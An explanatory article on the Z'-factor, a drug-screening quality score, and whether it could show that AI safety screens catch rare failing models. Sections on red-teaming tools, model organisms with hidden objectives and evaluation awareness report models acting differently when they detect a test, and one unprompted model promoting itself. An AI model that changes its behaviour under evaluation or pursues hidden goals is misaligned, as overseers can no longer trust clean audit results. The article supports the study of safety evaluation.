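# The Z'-factor and AI safety screens: can the separation of controls show that a screen will find rare failing models?

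## What is a screen, and why does it need controls?

The Z'-factor (read "Z-prime factor") is a score that drug-discovery laboratories use to judge whether a test is good enough for searching through large numbers of chemicals. It measures the gap between the test's results for samples known to be active and samples known to be inactive, relative to the noise in each group. Developers of artificial intelligence run a similar search when they test versions of an AI model for unsafe behaviour. Nobody appears to have published a Z'-factor for such a search, so using the score there rests on an analogy with drug discovery, where laboratories have used it for decades.

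### How a drug screen works

An assay is a laboratory test that gives each sample a measured signal, such as the brightness of a dye. A screen applies one assay to many candidates to pick out the few that need follow-up. In high-throughput screening, robots do this on plastic plates with a grid of small wells, often 384 to a plate. Each test well usually holds one compound with the enzyme or cells under study, and a machine reads the signal from every well. In the first pass, a compound often gets a single measurement.

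In *High-throughput Screening and Sensitized Bacteria Identify an M. tuberculosis Dihydrofolate Reductase Inhibitor* (2012), Kumar, Zhang and colleagues screened 32,000 compounds in search of a tuberculosis drug. They wanted a compound that blocks dihydrofolate reductase (DHFR), an enzyme the tuberculosis bacterium needs to make DNA and proteins. DHFR uses up a helper molecule called NADPH as it works. After a fixed time, the researchers added a second enzyme, diaphorase, and a dye that becomes fluorescent in proportion to the NADPH left. A bright well therefore meant that DHFR had done little work, possibly because the compound in that well had blocked it.

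The screen took four days, at 25 plates a day. On every plate, 16 wells contained the enzyme and the solvent that carries the compounds, with no compound at all. These were the negative controls, samples known to lack the property sought. Another 16 wells contained methotrexate, a drug already known to block the enzyme, and served as positive controls, samples known to have the property. The researchers then used each plate's own controls to turn brightness into a percentage:

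inhibition = 100% × (signal − mean of negative controls) ÷ (mean of positive controls − mean of negative controls)

If the solvent wells on a plate averaged 1,000 units of brightness and the methotrexate wells 4,000, a compound that measured 2,200 would score 40%. Kumar and colleagues counted a compound as a hit if it scored above a threshold of 30%. Fifty-two compounds did, or 0.16% of the library.

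A hit is a candidate whose result passed the threshold, and a true hit is one that also has the property the screen is looking for. When Kumar and colleagues tested selected hits again, three compounds inhibited the enzyme consistently. They then ran a counter-screen, a test for compounds that interfere with the assay itself, using diaphorase without DHFR. Two of the three compounds acted on diaphorase, which left one compound out of 32,000.

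Losses on this scale are common. In *Inhibitors of the integrase–transportin-SR2 interaction block HIV nuclear import*, Demeulemeester, Blokken and colleagues (2018) found 409 initial hits among 25,608 compounds and retested every hit, noting that false positives often dominate such lists. A review of work on Chagas disease, *High Throughput Screening for Anti–Trypanosoma cruzi Drug Discovery*, describes a screen of 303,224 compounds that yielded 4,394 hits, many of which later failed to reproduce in a similar assay. The review attributes this to the likely poor quality of the chemicals.

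### What the controls are for

Suppose one of the tuberculosis plates had produced no hits. Perhaps none of its 320 or so compounds blocks DHFR, or perhaps the diaphorase had gone bad, which would have left every well dark whatever it contained. The methotrexate wells distinguish the two cases. If they glow, the assay could detect a strong inhibitor on that plate that day. If they are dark too, the plate gives no information about its compounds, and the researchers have to run it again. Reagents do decay. Kumar and colleagues measured a 2.42% loss of NADPH over 150 minutes and made up fresh solutions every three hours during the screen.

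A plate full of hits is just as hard to interpret. If the DHFR had lost its activity in storage, it would not have used up the NADPH, and every well would have glowed as though every compound in the library were a potent inhibitor. We could detect this fault from the solvent wells, because they would glow too.

Many faults are only partial. The Assay Guidance Manual, a handbook from the drug company Eli Lilly and the US National Center for Advancing Translational Sciences, warns of edge effects, which arise for instance when the outer wells of a plate lose more liquid to evaporation than the inner ones. Kumar and colleagues kept their controls in the outermost columns, where an edge effect would shift the control readings and, with them, the percentage scale for every compound on the plate. For a new assay, the manual recommends a three-day trial before screening, with high, middle and low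 signals interleaved across the whole plate. Repeated readings of each signal must agree closely, and the high and low signals must be well separated. Some laboratories also check plates during the screen. *Modulation of HIV-1 capsid multimerization by sennoside A and sennoside B* (2023) analysed only the plates whose Z'-factor exceeded 0.5.

Finding a suitable positive control can take some work. Demeulemeester and colleagues were looking for compounds that stop an HIV protein, integrase, from binding to a human protein, transportin-SR2. Their assay gave a signal when tagged copies of the two proteins bound to each other, so an untagged copy of either one should compete for the binding and block the signal. Untagged integrase did not block it fully, most likely because integrase molecules clump together. Untagged transportin-SR2 did, so they chose it as the control. With integrase as the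 only control, a good assay would have looked mediocre. The choice of control therefore affects how good an assay appears, even when the assay itself is unchanged.

### Thresholds and errors

Kumar and colleagues set the threshold at 30% inhibition, and Demeulemeester and colleagues set it at 50%. Other groups calculate the threshold from the noise. *Gametocyte-specific and all-blood-stage transmission-blocking chemotypes discovered from high throughput screening* (2022), a search for malaria drugs, set it three standard deviations above the average of all the compounds (the standard deviation measures how widely readings scatter around their mean). This came to 41% inhibition, and 960 of 119,059 compounds passed. If readings follow a bell curve, about one inactive sample in 740 exceeds such a threshold by chance, so a library of that size would produce roughly 160 hits even if no compound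 had any effect.

Repeating the measurement removes most of these accidents. *The “TSH Receptor Glo Assay”* reports a screen of 48,224 molecules for an effect on the receptor through which a hormone stimulates the thyroid. The researchers set the threshold three standard deviations above the negative control, tested every molecule on two plates and required it to pass on both. If the noise on the two plates is independent, chance alone would put about 65 inactive molecules over the threshold on one plate, but fewer than one on both. Sixty-three molecules passed. When the researchers tested the 21 strongest on cells that lack the receptor, two still produced a signal. Repetition could not remove those two because their effect on the assay was real, though unrelated to the receptor.

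A table with invented counts gives the vocabulary for such errors. Imagine a screen of 10,000 compounds, of which 100 are really active.

| | Really active | Really inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as hits | 80 | 99 | 179 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,801 | 9,821 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of candidates that have the property, here 1%. Sensitivity is the share of active compounds that the screen flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of inactive compounds that it flags, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. Specificity is one minus that rate, or 99%. A lower threshold would generally catch more of the 20 missed compounds but also raise more false alarms.

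Even with 99% specificity, fewer than half of the 179 hits are active compounds, because inactive compounds far outnumber active ones. If the library contained only 10 active compounds and the error rates were the same, about 8 of 108 hits would be active.

In a real screen, nobody knows the column totals. Researchers retest the flagged compounds, which reveals most of their false positives, but they rarely retest the thousands that were not flagged, so the 20 misses go undetected. The positive controls are the only wells on the plate that researchers know beforehand to be active, so they are the plate's only direct evidence about sensitivity. That evidence applies strictly to methotrexate at the dose used. Kumar and colleagues chose a dose that fully inhibited the enzyme, but they meant their threshold to catch compounds with less than a third of that effect.

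### Screening AI models

An AI developer has many versions of a model to test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, mentions "snapshots" taken at various points in training and a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. A model variant is any such version, whether a training checkpoint or a copy with extra training. A failing model is a variant with the unsafe property the developer wants to catch.

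Developers look for unsafe behaviour through red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to provoke it, and through other evaluations. AI models now do much of this work. In Petri, a testing tool from Anthropic, an auditor model converses with the model under test, and a judge model scores the conversation. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a related tool that measures how often one chosen behaviour appears. One model invents scenarios that might bring the behaviour out, and another plays through them, simulating both the user and the results of any software tools the tested model tries to use. Each complete test interaction is called a rollout. The judge model scores each rollout from 1 to 10, and the elicitation rate is the share of rollouts in which the behaviour appears, which in Bloom means a score of 7 or more. A safety screen is a fixed procedure of this sort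 that gives each variant a score for unsafe behaviour. It also needs a second threshold, on the variant's overall score, to determine which variants count as hits.

As with an empty plate, a safety screen that finds nothing is ambiguous. The model may be safe, or the test may have been too weak to bring out the failure. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran about 4,100 automated sessions, drawn from some 2,100 scenarios, and published a list of blind spots. For example, most sessions were in English, and coverage of very long tasks and of several AI models working together was thin. Anthropic also accepts that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of sessions to characterise well.

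AI screens face a further difficulty because a model, unlike a compound, may behave differently when it is being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's figures for the later Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal states indicated that it was treating the situation as a test and that this shaped some choice it made. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed as a result. Without one, it is hard to say how far such awareness should lower confidence in a clean audit.

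Safety researchers have something like a positive control in the model organism, a model they deliberately train or prompt to have a known flaw so that they can test detection methods on it. Gupta and colleagues used model organisms because they generally could not tell how common a behaviour really was in the ordinary models they tested. They made ten by giving a model standing instructions to show some quirk, then ran 50 rollouts on each and on the same model without the instructions. They hid the instructions from the models that conducted and judged the rollouts. Separately, Anthropic ran 100 independent red-teaming rollouts on each training stage of a model with a hidden objective and recorded how often the model revealed it.

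The parts of the two kinds of screen match up roughly as follows.

| Drug screen | Safety screen |
|---|---|
| Compound | Model variant |
| Well and its measured signal | Set of rollouts and the elicitation rate |
| Plate reader | Judge model |
| Known active (positive control) | Model organism |
| Solvent only (negative control) | Model taken to be safe |
| Hit | Variant whose score passes the threshold |
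| True hit | Failing model |

The comparison with a chemical screen is weakest for the negative control. A chemist knows that a solvent well contains no inhibitor because none was added, but a developer can only assume that an ordinary model is safe, and may be wrong. In the Bloom experiment, for example, one of the unprompted models promoted itself about as often as the copy instructed to do so.

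The two fields also use their results differently. A drug laboratory acts on its hits. If it misses an active compound, it loses an opportunity, but an empty result does not lead to any patient receiving a drug. A developer deciding whether to release a model hopes for an empty result and may act on it, so the more serious error is failing to flag a failing model. Confirmatory tests on flagged variants cannot reveal that error. The developer can check whether the screen gives clearly different scores to model organisms and to models taken to be safe, and the Z'-factor measures that separation. The question is whether a good Z'-factor would give the developer reason to trust a clean result on a model whose flaws, if it has any, nobody introduced deliberately.

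## How is the Z'-factor calculated, and what does it say?

Before 1999, laboratories had no agreed way to compare the quality of assays. Zhang, Chung and Oldenburg (1999) proposed one in *A simple statistical parameter for use in evaluation and validation*. They wanted a number that reflected both the distance between strong and weak signals and the scatter in the measurements. It also had to be unitless, so that researchers could compare assays that work in different ways. They called it the screening window coefficient, or Z-factor. The version calculated from control samples alone is the Z'-factor, or Z'.

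### What the older ratios left out

The simplest older measure is the signal-to-background ratio, which is the mean reading of the bright wells divided by the mean reading of the dark ones. *Statistical Evaluation of HTS Assays for Enzymatic Hydrolysis of β-Keto Esters* gives a ratio above 3 as the rule of thumb for a good assay. But the ratio doesn't measure scatter, so it can be high even when many readings from the two groups overlap. It also depends on the baseline. If the two sets of controls average 100 and 10, the ratio is 10. Adding a constant glow of 90 units to every well lowers it to 1.9, although the two groups are still just as easy to tell apart.

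The signal-to-noise ratio improves on the signal-to-background ratio by including the standard deviation of the background, but it leaves out the scatter among the bright wells. *Better metrics for comparing instruments and assays*, a note from the instrument maker Molecular Devices, gives an example adapted from the 1999 paper. Reader A has a signal-to-background ratio of 5 and a signal-to-noise ratio of 12. Reader B scores higher on both, with 12 and 32, but its bright wells vary so much that their readings spread down towards the background. Z' therefore ranks reader A higher, at 0.5 compared with 0.1 for reader B.

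### Building the score

Suppose the positive controls on a plate average 100 units with a standard deviation of 5, and the negative controls average 10 with a standard deviation of 4. *Calculating a Z-factor to assess the quality of a screening assay*, a guide from the statistics software company GraphPad, sets out the calculation in steps.

1. Go up three standard deviations from the negative mean: 10 + 3 × 4 = 22. Nearly all inactive samples should read below this.
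2. Come down three standard deviations from the positive mean: 100 − 3 × 5 = 85. Nearly all samples as active as the positive control should read above this.
3. Subtract one limit from the other: 85 − 22 = 63. This is the separation band, a range in which hardly any control of either kind should fall.
4. Divide by the distance between the two means, the dynamic range: 63 ÷ 90 = 0.7.

The usual formula does the same in one line:

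Z' = 1 − 3 × (SD of positive controls + SD of negative controls) ÷ |mean of positive controls − mean of negative controls|

For this plate, Z' = 1 − 27 ÷ 90 = 0.7. Noise takes up 30% of the distance between the averages, leaving 70% clear. The vertical bars make the difference positive, so the formula also works when active compounds make the wells darker. A constant glow in every well or a change of units does not change the result.

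Using three standard deviations is a convention, and GraphPad says two or four would be just as defensible. Our plate would score 0.8 with two and 0.6 with four. The "nearly all" in the first two steps assumes that the readings follow a bell curve. If they don't, as many as 11% can lie more than three standard deviations from their mean, and the supposedly clear band may contain controls.

The score also depends on how many wells each compound gets in the screen. Averaging several wells reduces random noise, so Chai, Goktug and Chen, in *Assay Validation in High Throughput Screening*, divide the standard deviations by the square root of the number of wells. With four wells per compound, the example rises from 0.7 to 0.85, and an assay at 0.4 would reach 0.7. This works only if the noise is independent from well to well. If a reagent has decayed, all four wells share the same error, and averaging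 does not remove it.

Z' is estimated from a limited number of controls. If the true value for our plate is 0.7, an estimate from 16 positive and 16 negative control wells, the number Kumar and colleagues used in their tuberculosis screen, will typically be off by about 0.04. With four wells of each, the typical error is about 0.09, which is enough to move an assay across a cutoff by chance.

### Reading the scale

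When both sets of controls are equally noisy, each value of Z' corresponds to a fixed distance between their means, measured in standard deviations. The last column below gives the share of inactive samples that would fall on the wrong side of a threshold halfway between the means, assuming a bell curve.

| Z' | Distance between means, in standard deviations | Inactive samples past the halfway point |
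|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 20 | practically none |
| 0.5 | 12 | 1 in a billion |
| 0.4 | 10 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 0.2 | 7.5 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 0 | 6 | 1 in 740 |
| −0.2 | 5 | 1 in 160 |
| −1 | 3 | 1 in 15 |

A Z'-factor of 1 would require readings with no noise, so no real assay reaches it. At 0.5, the clear band is half as wide as the distance between the means. At 0, the two three-standard-deviation limits meet, leaving no clear band. Below 0, the limits cross, and screening is "essentially impossible" under the standard classification.

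This judgement is strict for an assay that misplaces one control in 740, or even one in 160, because screeners rarely put the threshold halfway between the control means. In an assay with Z' = 0 and equal noise, Kumar and colleagues' 30% threshold would be 1.8 standard deviations above the negative mean. About 3.6% of inactive samples would pass it, which is about 1,150 false hits in a library of 32,000. At Z' = 0.5, the same threshold would let through about five.

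The scale is also uneven. Halving the noise halves the distance from 1, so an assay at 0.5 rises to 0.75, and halving the noise again raises it to 0.875. Near the top of the scale, a small rise in the score can therefore represent a large improvement in the assay. Because the formula adds the two standard deviations, assays with the same score can have different patterns of noise. Our plate would still score 0.7 if the positive controls had a standard deviation of 1 and the negative controls 8, but far more inactive compounds would then give high readings by chance.

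### Outliers

One bad well can sharply lower Z'. Suppose the dispenser misses one of the example plate's 16 positive controls, so that the well reads 10 like an untreated one, while the other 31 controls are unaffected. The standard deviation of the positive controls rises from 5 to 23, their mean falls to about 94, and Z' drops from 0.7 to 0.04.

Many laboratories therefore calculate a robust Z', which has the same formula as the ordinary one but uses medians instead of means and the median absolute deviation instead of the standard deviation. *Low-viscosity matrix suspension culture enables scalable analysis of patient-derived organoids and tumoroids* gives both formulas. The median absolute deviation is the median distance of the readings from their group's median, so a single extreme reading hardly changes it. If the readings follow a bell curve, it is only about two-thirds of the standard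 deviation. Unless the analyst multiplies it by 1.48, the robust score will be higher than the ordinary one even on a plate with no outliers. Reports do not always distinguish the two scores. *Shining light on drug discovery*, a 2025 search for inhibitors of a protein called TopBP1, uses medians and median absolute deviations but calls the result simply the Z'-factor.

*Statistical Foundations*, the screening software documentation from the instrument maker NanoTemper, recommends calculating both versions, since a large difference between them points to outliers. This seems wiser than relying on the robust version alone, because a dispenser that misses one control in 16 may also be missing one compound in 16, and the robust score would not show the fault.

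### Z and Z'

Z' can be calculated before anyone has tested a compound. The original Z-factor uses the test samples in place of one set of controls. Birmingham, Selfors and colleagues (2009) explain in *Statistical Methods for Analysis of High-Throughput RNA Interference Screens* that researchers often use Z' while developing an assay and may use Z during the screen to see how the assay performs on real samples.

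Most compounds in an ordinary library do nothing, so their readings cluster near those of the negative controls, and it is more informative to compare them with the positive controls. Suppose the compounds on our plate average 13 units with a standard deviation of 7. Then Z = 1 − 3 × (5 + 7) ÷ (100 − 13), or about 0.59, compared with a Z' of 0.7. The compounds scatter more than the solvent wells because some of them glow, stick to the plastic or have weak effects. Z therefore depends on the library as well as the assay. A plate with many active compounds would have a wide scatter and a poor Z even if the assay worked properly.

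Screens rarely achieve the quality seen in pilot runs with controls, according to ICCB-Longwood's *Data Analysis/Informatics*, a guide from a screening facility at Harvard Medical School.

The names are easy to confuse. GraphPad calls the control-only calculation the Z-factor, without the prime. Neither score is related to the z-score of ordinary statistics, which is the number of standard deviations between a reading and the mean.

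### Where the 0.5 cutoff came from

*Z' Does Not Need to Be > 0.5* (Bar and Zweifach, 2020) describes a score above 0.5 as "essentially a universal requirement" for an assay to move to high-throughput screening. Its examples are a funding announcement from the US National Institutes of Health and the entry rules of the European Lead Factory, a drug-discovery programme.

Zhang and colleagues probably never intended 0.5 to be a pass mark. They classed assays from 0.5 up to 1 as excellent, but they also mentioned successful screens of their own with scores from 0.2 to 0.6. The published article labelled assays between 0 and 0.5 "double", which Oldenburg confirmed in a 2018 email to Zweifach was a misprint for "doable". Bar and Zweifach speculate that the confusion helped to turn 0.5 into a pass mark. *Cell fiber-based 3D tissue array for drug response assay* repeated "double assay" in 2022 and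 set 0.5 as its own minimum, and *Genome‐wide siRNA library screening identifies human host factors* repeated the misprint in 2025. GraphPad labels the range from 0 to 0.5 "marginal".

The Assay Guidance Manual is inconsistent about the minimum Z'. Bar and Zweifach found four chapters that recommend more than 0.5 without giving a reason, while the chapter on validating assays recommends at least 0.4. They trace the lower figure to two papers from Eli Lilly. In the first, the researchers found that assays with a signal window of 2 or more had reasonable power to identify active compounds. The signal window is an older measure that divides the separation band by the standard deviation of the high signal instead of by the dynamic range. On our plate it is 63 ÷ 5 = 12.6. The second paper matched a signal window of 2 to a Z' of roughly 0.3 to 0.4.

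The match is loose because the two measures treat noise differently. A signal window of 2 corresponds to a Z' of 0.25 if both signals are equally noisy, and to 0.4 if the low signal has no noise. The manual accepts an assay that meets either standard on every plate, so an assay with equally noisy signals could pass on its signal window with a Z' well below 0.4.

Harvard's facility has changed its minimum Z'-factor. Kraybill's 2005 *Quantitative Assay Evaluation and Optimization* gave 0.5 as the absolute minimum and called only scores above 0.7 "good". The current ICCB-Longwood guide sets the minimum for small molecules at 0.4 and calls scores above 0.6 robust. Both documents base their figures on the general experience of the facility's users. The University of Arizona's screening centre uses 0.5 for biochemical assays and 0.4 for assays on living cells, which are harder to keep steady.

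Standards are lower still for RNA interference (RNAi) screens, in which researchers put short pieces of RNA into cells to switch off a different gene in each well. Birmingham and colleagues compared more than 19 such screens with more than 13 small-molecule screens on mammalian cells, all from the Harvard facility. The median signal-to-background ratio of the RNAi screens was about half that of the small-molecule screens. Their readings varied about twice as much relative to the mean (a median of 26.5% against 13.4%), and their Z' was frequently between 0 and 0.5. RNAi signals are weaker and more variable because the RNA does not enter all cells equally well, its full effect generally takes 48 to 72 hours, and the available positive controls tend to be weak.

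ICCB-Longwood reports that RNAi assays often have a Z'-factor below 0.5 even under the best conditions, but have "nonetheless been productive". Birmingham and colleagues found that assays scoring 0 or more could identify hits that held up on further testing, provided they screened every plate two or three times. *Genome-wide RNAi screen for genes regulating glycolytic response to vemurafenib* treats anything above 0.1 as generally acceptable for the field, though its own controls averaged 0.60 or better.

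A high score still has some value. AZoLifeSciences' *Quality of lab procedures has a big impact on discovery of effective drugs* (2020) describes a review in which higher scores were associated with higher hit rates. But the 0.5 cutoff is a convention, and nobody derived it from the number of active compounds that an assay would miss.

### The rest of a validation

The Assay Guidance Manual includes Z' as one of many checks, and its validation chapter assumes that the assay has already been shown to be biologically relevant. Z' cannot establish biological relevance, because an assay can separate its controls perfectly while measuring something of no use to patients.

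Researchers first check that each reagent survives storage, repeated freezing and thawing, and the delays of a working day. Because solvent can affect enzymes and cells, they also run the assay with different amounts of it and choose one amount for all later tests.

Next comes the three-day trial with its interleaved high, medium and low signals. Chai and colleagues describe the usual form as three plates a day, with fresh samples each day and a different order of columns on each plate, so that each signal appears in every part of the plate. These are the main requirements:

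| Check | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Separation of high and low signals | Z' of at least 0.4, or signal window of at least 2, on every plate |
| Scatter of each signal | Standard deviation no more than 20% of the mean (a low signal may instead have a standard deviation no larger than those of the other two) |
| Scatter of the medium signal, as percent activity | Standard deviation no more than 20 percentage points |
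| Position on the plate | No general pattern of drift or edge effects of 20% or more |
| Outliers | Fewer than 2% of wells |
| Consistency between plates and days | Shift in the medium signal equivalent to no more than a twofold change in potency |

The medium signal usually comes from a control compound at the concentration that produces half its full effect. Chai and colleagues regard this signal as crucial for judging whether the assay can capture hits, but Z' does not include it. Readings in the middle of the range can be much less stable than those at the ends. If a robot dispenses 20% too much of an inhibitor with a standard dose-response curve, a well at the half-effect concentration goes from 50% to about 55% inhibition. A well with a hundred times that concentration, as a strong positive control might have, goes from 99.0% to 99.2%. The error would barely change the strong control's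 reading, but it could push a moderately active compound across the hit threshold.

The medium signal is also sensitive to changes between days. For many assays, a shift of 15 percentage points near the middle of the range corresponds to a twofold change in a compound's apparent potency. If the shift is larger, a compound's chance of becoming a hit depends noticeably on the day it is tested.

Z' can also miss position effects. The manual gives an example in which the first column of a plate averages 10.6, the tenth 13.8 and the whole plate 12.2. The drift is (13.8 − 10.6) ÷ 12.2, or 26%, which is too much. If all the controls were in one or two neighbouring columns, their readings could agree closely while those of the compounds rose steadily across the plate. *mQC*, a paper on screening drug combinations, warns that Z' may not hold when the controls are on one side of a plate with strong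 position effects.

The shape of the pattern often reveals the cause. According to Chai and colleagues, high readings around the edge usually occur because the outer wells warm up faster, and low readings because of evaporation during long incubations. Some robots transfer compounds with metal pins, and poorly washed pins carry traces from one plate to the next. Changing the order of the columns exposes this carryover, because a pin that has just been in a strong inhibitor then leaves a trace in a well meant to have none. In an ordinary screen, the controls stay in the same positions on every plate, so the same pins would keep touching the same controls and nobody would notice the contamination.

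Plates also differ, so the manual recommends comparing compounds with controls on the same plate. In one of its examples, the raw signals vary across three plates. The medium signal shifts by the equivalent of a 1.2-fold change in potency when measured against each plate's own controls, well within the limit. Using the third plate's controls for all three raises the apparent shift to 2.0-fold, and the assay fails. A Z' calculated from controls on different plates can be wrong in either direction for the same reason. ICCB-Longwood asks for several independent experiments before a screen, each with at least one full plate on which half the wells are positive controls and half are negative.

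After the trial, the manual requires a replicate experiment with real compounds. Researchers choose 20 to 30 compounds with potencies spread over the range of interest and measure each in two separate runs. For each compound, they divide the potency from the first run by the potency from the second. In the manual's example of an acceptable assay, the average ratio is 0.90, and about 95% of the individual ratios should fall between 0.48 and 1.67. The manual allows limits as wide as 0.33 and 3, a threefold disagreement in either direction. It also gives two examples of assays that fail. In the first, the average ratio is close to 1, but the runs disagree too much on individual compounds. In the second, one run gives potencies consistently about twice as high as those from the other run.

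For some assays, more wells per compound will not solve the problem. One binding assay in the manual failed the replicate experiment when it used one well at each concentration. With four, it met the requirement for scatter between compounds but still failed the one for overall agreement between runs.

A validation covers only the assay as it was at the time. Under the manual, a laboratory that replaces one piece of equipment with a similar one must run a four-plate comparison of the old and new procedures on the same day. For a new batch of a critical reagent, it must run another comparison on 20 to 30 compounds. It must repeat the three-day trial and the replicate experiment after a larger change, such as a different detection method or an operator new to the job, or after several small changes made at once.

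## Does a high Z'-factor mean that a screen will find the hits?

The positive control in a drug screen usually has a strong effect, like Kumar and colleagues' full dose of methotrexate. Many compounds worth finding have a much weaker effect, so an assay can separate its controls almost perfectly and still miss them. The number it misses depends on the strength of the compounds and the threshold the laboratory sets. Z' includes neither, but with a few assumptions we can use it to calculate the chance that a compound of a given strength will pass the threshold.

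### Compounds weaker than the control

Assume that readings follow a bell curve and have the same standard deviation at every level of activity. The formula for Z' then shortens to 1 − 6 × SD ÷ (distance between the control means), so the two means are 6 ÷ (1 − Z') standard deviations apart. Now take a compound with a fraction f of the positive control's effect. Its average reading is 6f ÷ (1 − Z') standard deviations above the negative mean. If the threshold is three standard deviations above the negative mean, then

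chance of detection = Φ(6f ÷ (1 − Z') − 3)

Here Φ (phi) is the standard normal distribution function. Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard deviations above the mean, so Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(3) is 99.9% and Φ(−3) is 0.1%.

At Z' = 0.5, the control means are 12 standard deviations apart. If the hit threshold is 3 standard deviations above the negative mean, a compound with half the positive control's effect averages 3 standard deviations above the threshold, and the screen catches it 99.9% of the time. A compound with a quarter of the effect averages right at the threshold, so the screen misses it half the time. A compound with a tenth of the effect averages 1.2 standard deviations above the negative mean, and the screen catches it about 4% of the time.

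| Z' | Full effect | Half | Quarter | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | practically 100% | practically 100% | practically 100% | 99.9% |
| 0.8 | practically 100% | practically 100% | practically 100% | 50% |
| 0.7 | practically 100% | practically 100% | 98% | 16% |
| 0.5 | practically 100% | 99.9% | 50% | 4% |
| 0.2 | practically 100% | 77% | 13% | 1% |
| 0 | 99.9% | 50% | 7% | 0.8% |

The controls directly test only the full-effect column, which hardly changes from top to bottom. Z' matters much more for weaker compounds. A compound has an even chance of being detected when its effect is a fraction f = (1 − Z') ÷ 2 of the control's, which is 25% at a Z' of 0.5 and 10% at 0.8. This rule applies to compounds that differ from the control only in strength. A compound that acts differently might not register at all.

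The overall sensitivity depends on these chances and on how many active compounds there are of each strength. Suppose a library contains 100 active compounds: 10 with half the control's effect, 30 with a quarter and 60 with a tenth. An assay at Z' = 0.5 would catch about 27 of them, and an assay at 0.8 about 70. If all 100 had half the control's effect, both assays would catch nearly all of them. The sensitivity of an assay at Z' = 0.5 could therefore be about 27% or nearly 100%, depending on the library.

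Repeated measurement also helps with weak compounds. With four wells per compound, an assay with a Z'-factor of 0.5 behaves like one with a Z'-factor of 0.75. Its chance of detecting a quarter-effect compound rises from 50% to 99.9%, but its chance of detecting a tenth-effect compound is still about 27%.

These figures apply only if the laboratory sets its threshold according to the noise. Many laboratories use a fixed percentage instead, and then an assay with a higher Z' can miss more weak compounds. With Kumar and colleagues' threshold of 30% inhibition, a compound whose true effect is 25% passes only if noise raises its reading by at least 5 percentage points. This happens 27% of the time at Z' = 0.5, but only about once in 740 attempts at Z' = 0.9, where there is less noise. Reducing the noise helps the laboratory detect such compounds only if it also lowers the threshold.

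### Power and simulated screens

The power of a test is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. In *Alternative Statistical Parameter for High-Throughput Screening Assay Quality Assessment*, Sui and Wu (2007) proposed replacing Z' with power. According to Bar and Zweifach, who later repeated and extended the analysis, Sui and Wu suggested reporting an assay's power to detect a compound that inhibits by 50%. They found that this power is about 50% for an assay with Z' = 0, if noise is constant and no more than one inactive compound in 1,000 passes, which agrees with the last row of the table above. They also found that assays whose noise is a constant fraction of the signal performed substantially worse.

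Bar and Zweifach also calculated how strong a compound must be for the screen to have an 80% chance of catching it. Under the same limit on false positives, the compound must cause about 32% inhibition at Z' = 0.5 and 58% at Z' = 0.1. The required strength rises steadily, by roughly 6 percentage points for each drop of 0.1 in Z', with no jump at 0.5 that would justify a cutoff there.

Power is calculated for compounds of one strength, but a real library contains compounds of many strengths. Bar and Zweifach therefore simulated a library of 40,000 compounds. Half had no effect, about 18,000 inhibited by 25% or less, about 1,900 by 25% to 50%, and only about 100 by more than 50%. For each value of Z', they added random noise to every compound's true effect to produce a measured effect, and averaged the results of 100 repetitions. They then lowered the selection threshold from 100% inhibition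 until only 80% of the selected compounds were strong, meaning that they truly inhibited by at least half. The table gives this threshold and the share of all strong compounds that passed it. In the last two columns, the noise at the negative control is ten times the noise at the positive control.

| Z' | Threshold, equal noise | Strong compounds found | Threshold, tenfold difference | Strong compounds found |
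|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 49% | nearly all | 50% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 84% | 58% | 73% |
| 0.3 | 59% | 72% | 71% | 48% |
| 0.1 | 67% | 58% | 90% | 24% |
| 0 | 72% | 53% | 98% | 17% |

The 84% at Z' = 0.5 is lower than the 99.9% that the formula gives for a half-effect compound because the thresholds differ. A threshold three standard deviations above the negative mean would be 25% inhibition in this assay, and nearly all the strong compounds would pass it, along with more than a thousand weaker ones. Bar and Zweifach's threshold of 53% removes most of the weaker compounds, but also strong compounds that are only just above 50%. The sensitivity of the screen therefore depends partly on how many compounds the laboratory is willing to retest.

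At Z' = 0, the screen selected 74 compounds, 59 of which were truly strong, and missed another 53 strong compounds. Bar and Zweifach consider results like these good enough to justify a screen. They write that finding 58% of the strong compounds at Z' = 0.1 "does not seem too bad". This is reasonable for a drug laboratory, but a developer screening AI models before release could not accept a 42% chance of missing a failing model.

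The last two columns show how much the results depend on how the noise is divided between the two controls, which Z' does not reflect. Most compounds in a library are inactive or weak, so their readings are about as noisy as the negative control's. Suppose an assay has Z' = 0.5, its negative control is ten times as noisy as its positive control, and noise falls steadily as activity increases. A threshold of three standard deviations of the negative control is then 45% inhibition, compared with 25% when the controls are equally noisy. A compound with half the positive control's effect passes about 71% of the time instead of 99.9%, and one with a quarter of the effect passes about 4% of the time instead of 50%. For this reason, Bar and Zweifach conclude that Z' can meaningfully compare two assays only if the ratio of the noise at the two controls is the same in both.

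They recommend reporting this ratio with Z' and using both to choose a threshold. In their example, an assay has a Z' of 0.25 and a sevenfold difference in noise. A threshold of 70% to 75% inhibition would find roughly 40% to 50% of the strong compounds, and about a fifth of the apparent hits would prove weaker when retested. The researchers could then argue that the target is important enough to accept those losses.

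A laboratory can also raise Z' in ways that make hits harder to find. Bar and Zweifach give an example from their own search for compounds that stop the chemical phorbol dibutyrate from binding to its target. Phorbol dibutyrate binds at concentrations of a few nanomoles per litre, but they used 100 in the screen because the larger signal brought Z' above 0.5. They suspect that this excess prevented them from finding compounds that compete for the same binding site. By standard binding theory, if phorbol dibutyrate occupies half its targets at 5 nanomoles per litre, raising its concentration from 5 to 100 means that a competitor must be about ten times as concentrated to block half the binding.

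### What a real screen missed

Simulations depend on an assumed library, and nobody knows the true distribution of activity in a real one. To measure a screen's misses, researchers have to examine the compounds that failed the threshold as thoroughly as those that passed. *Probing the primary screening efficiency by multiple replicate testing* (2005) describes an early attempt, in which a team tested about 25,000 random compounds several times with two detection methods. At least 65% of hits were active again at or above the hit limit.

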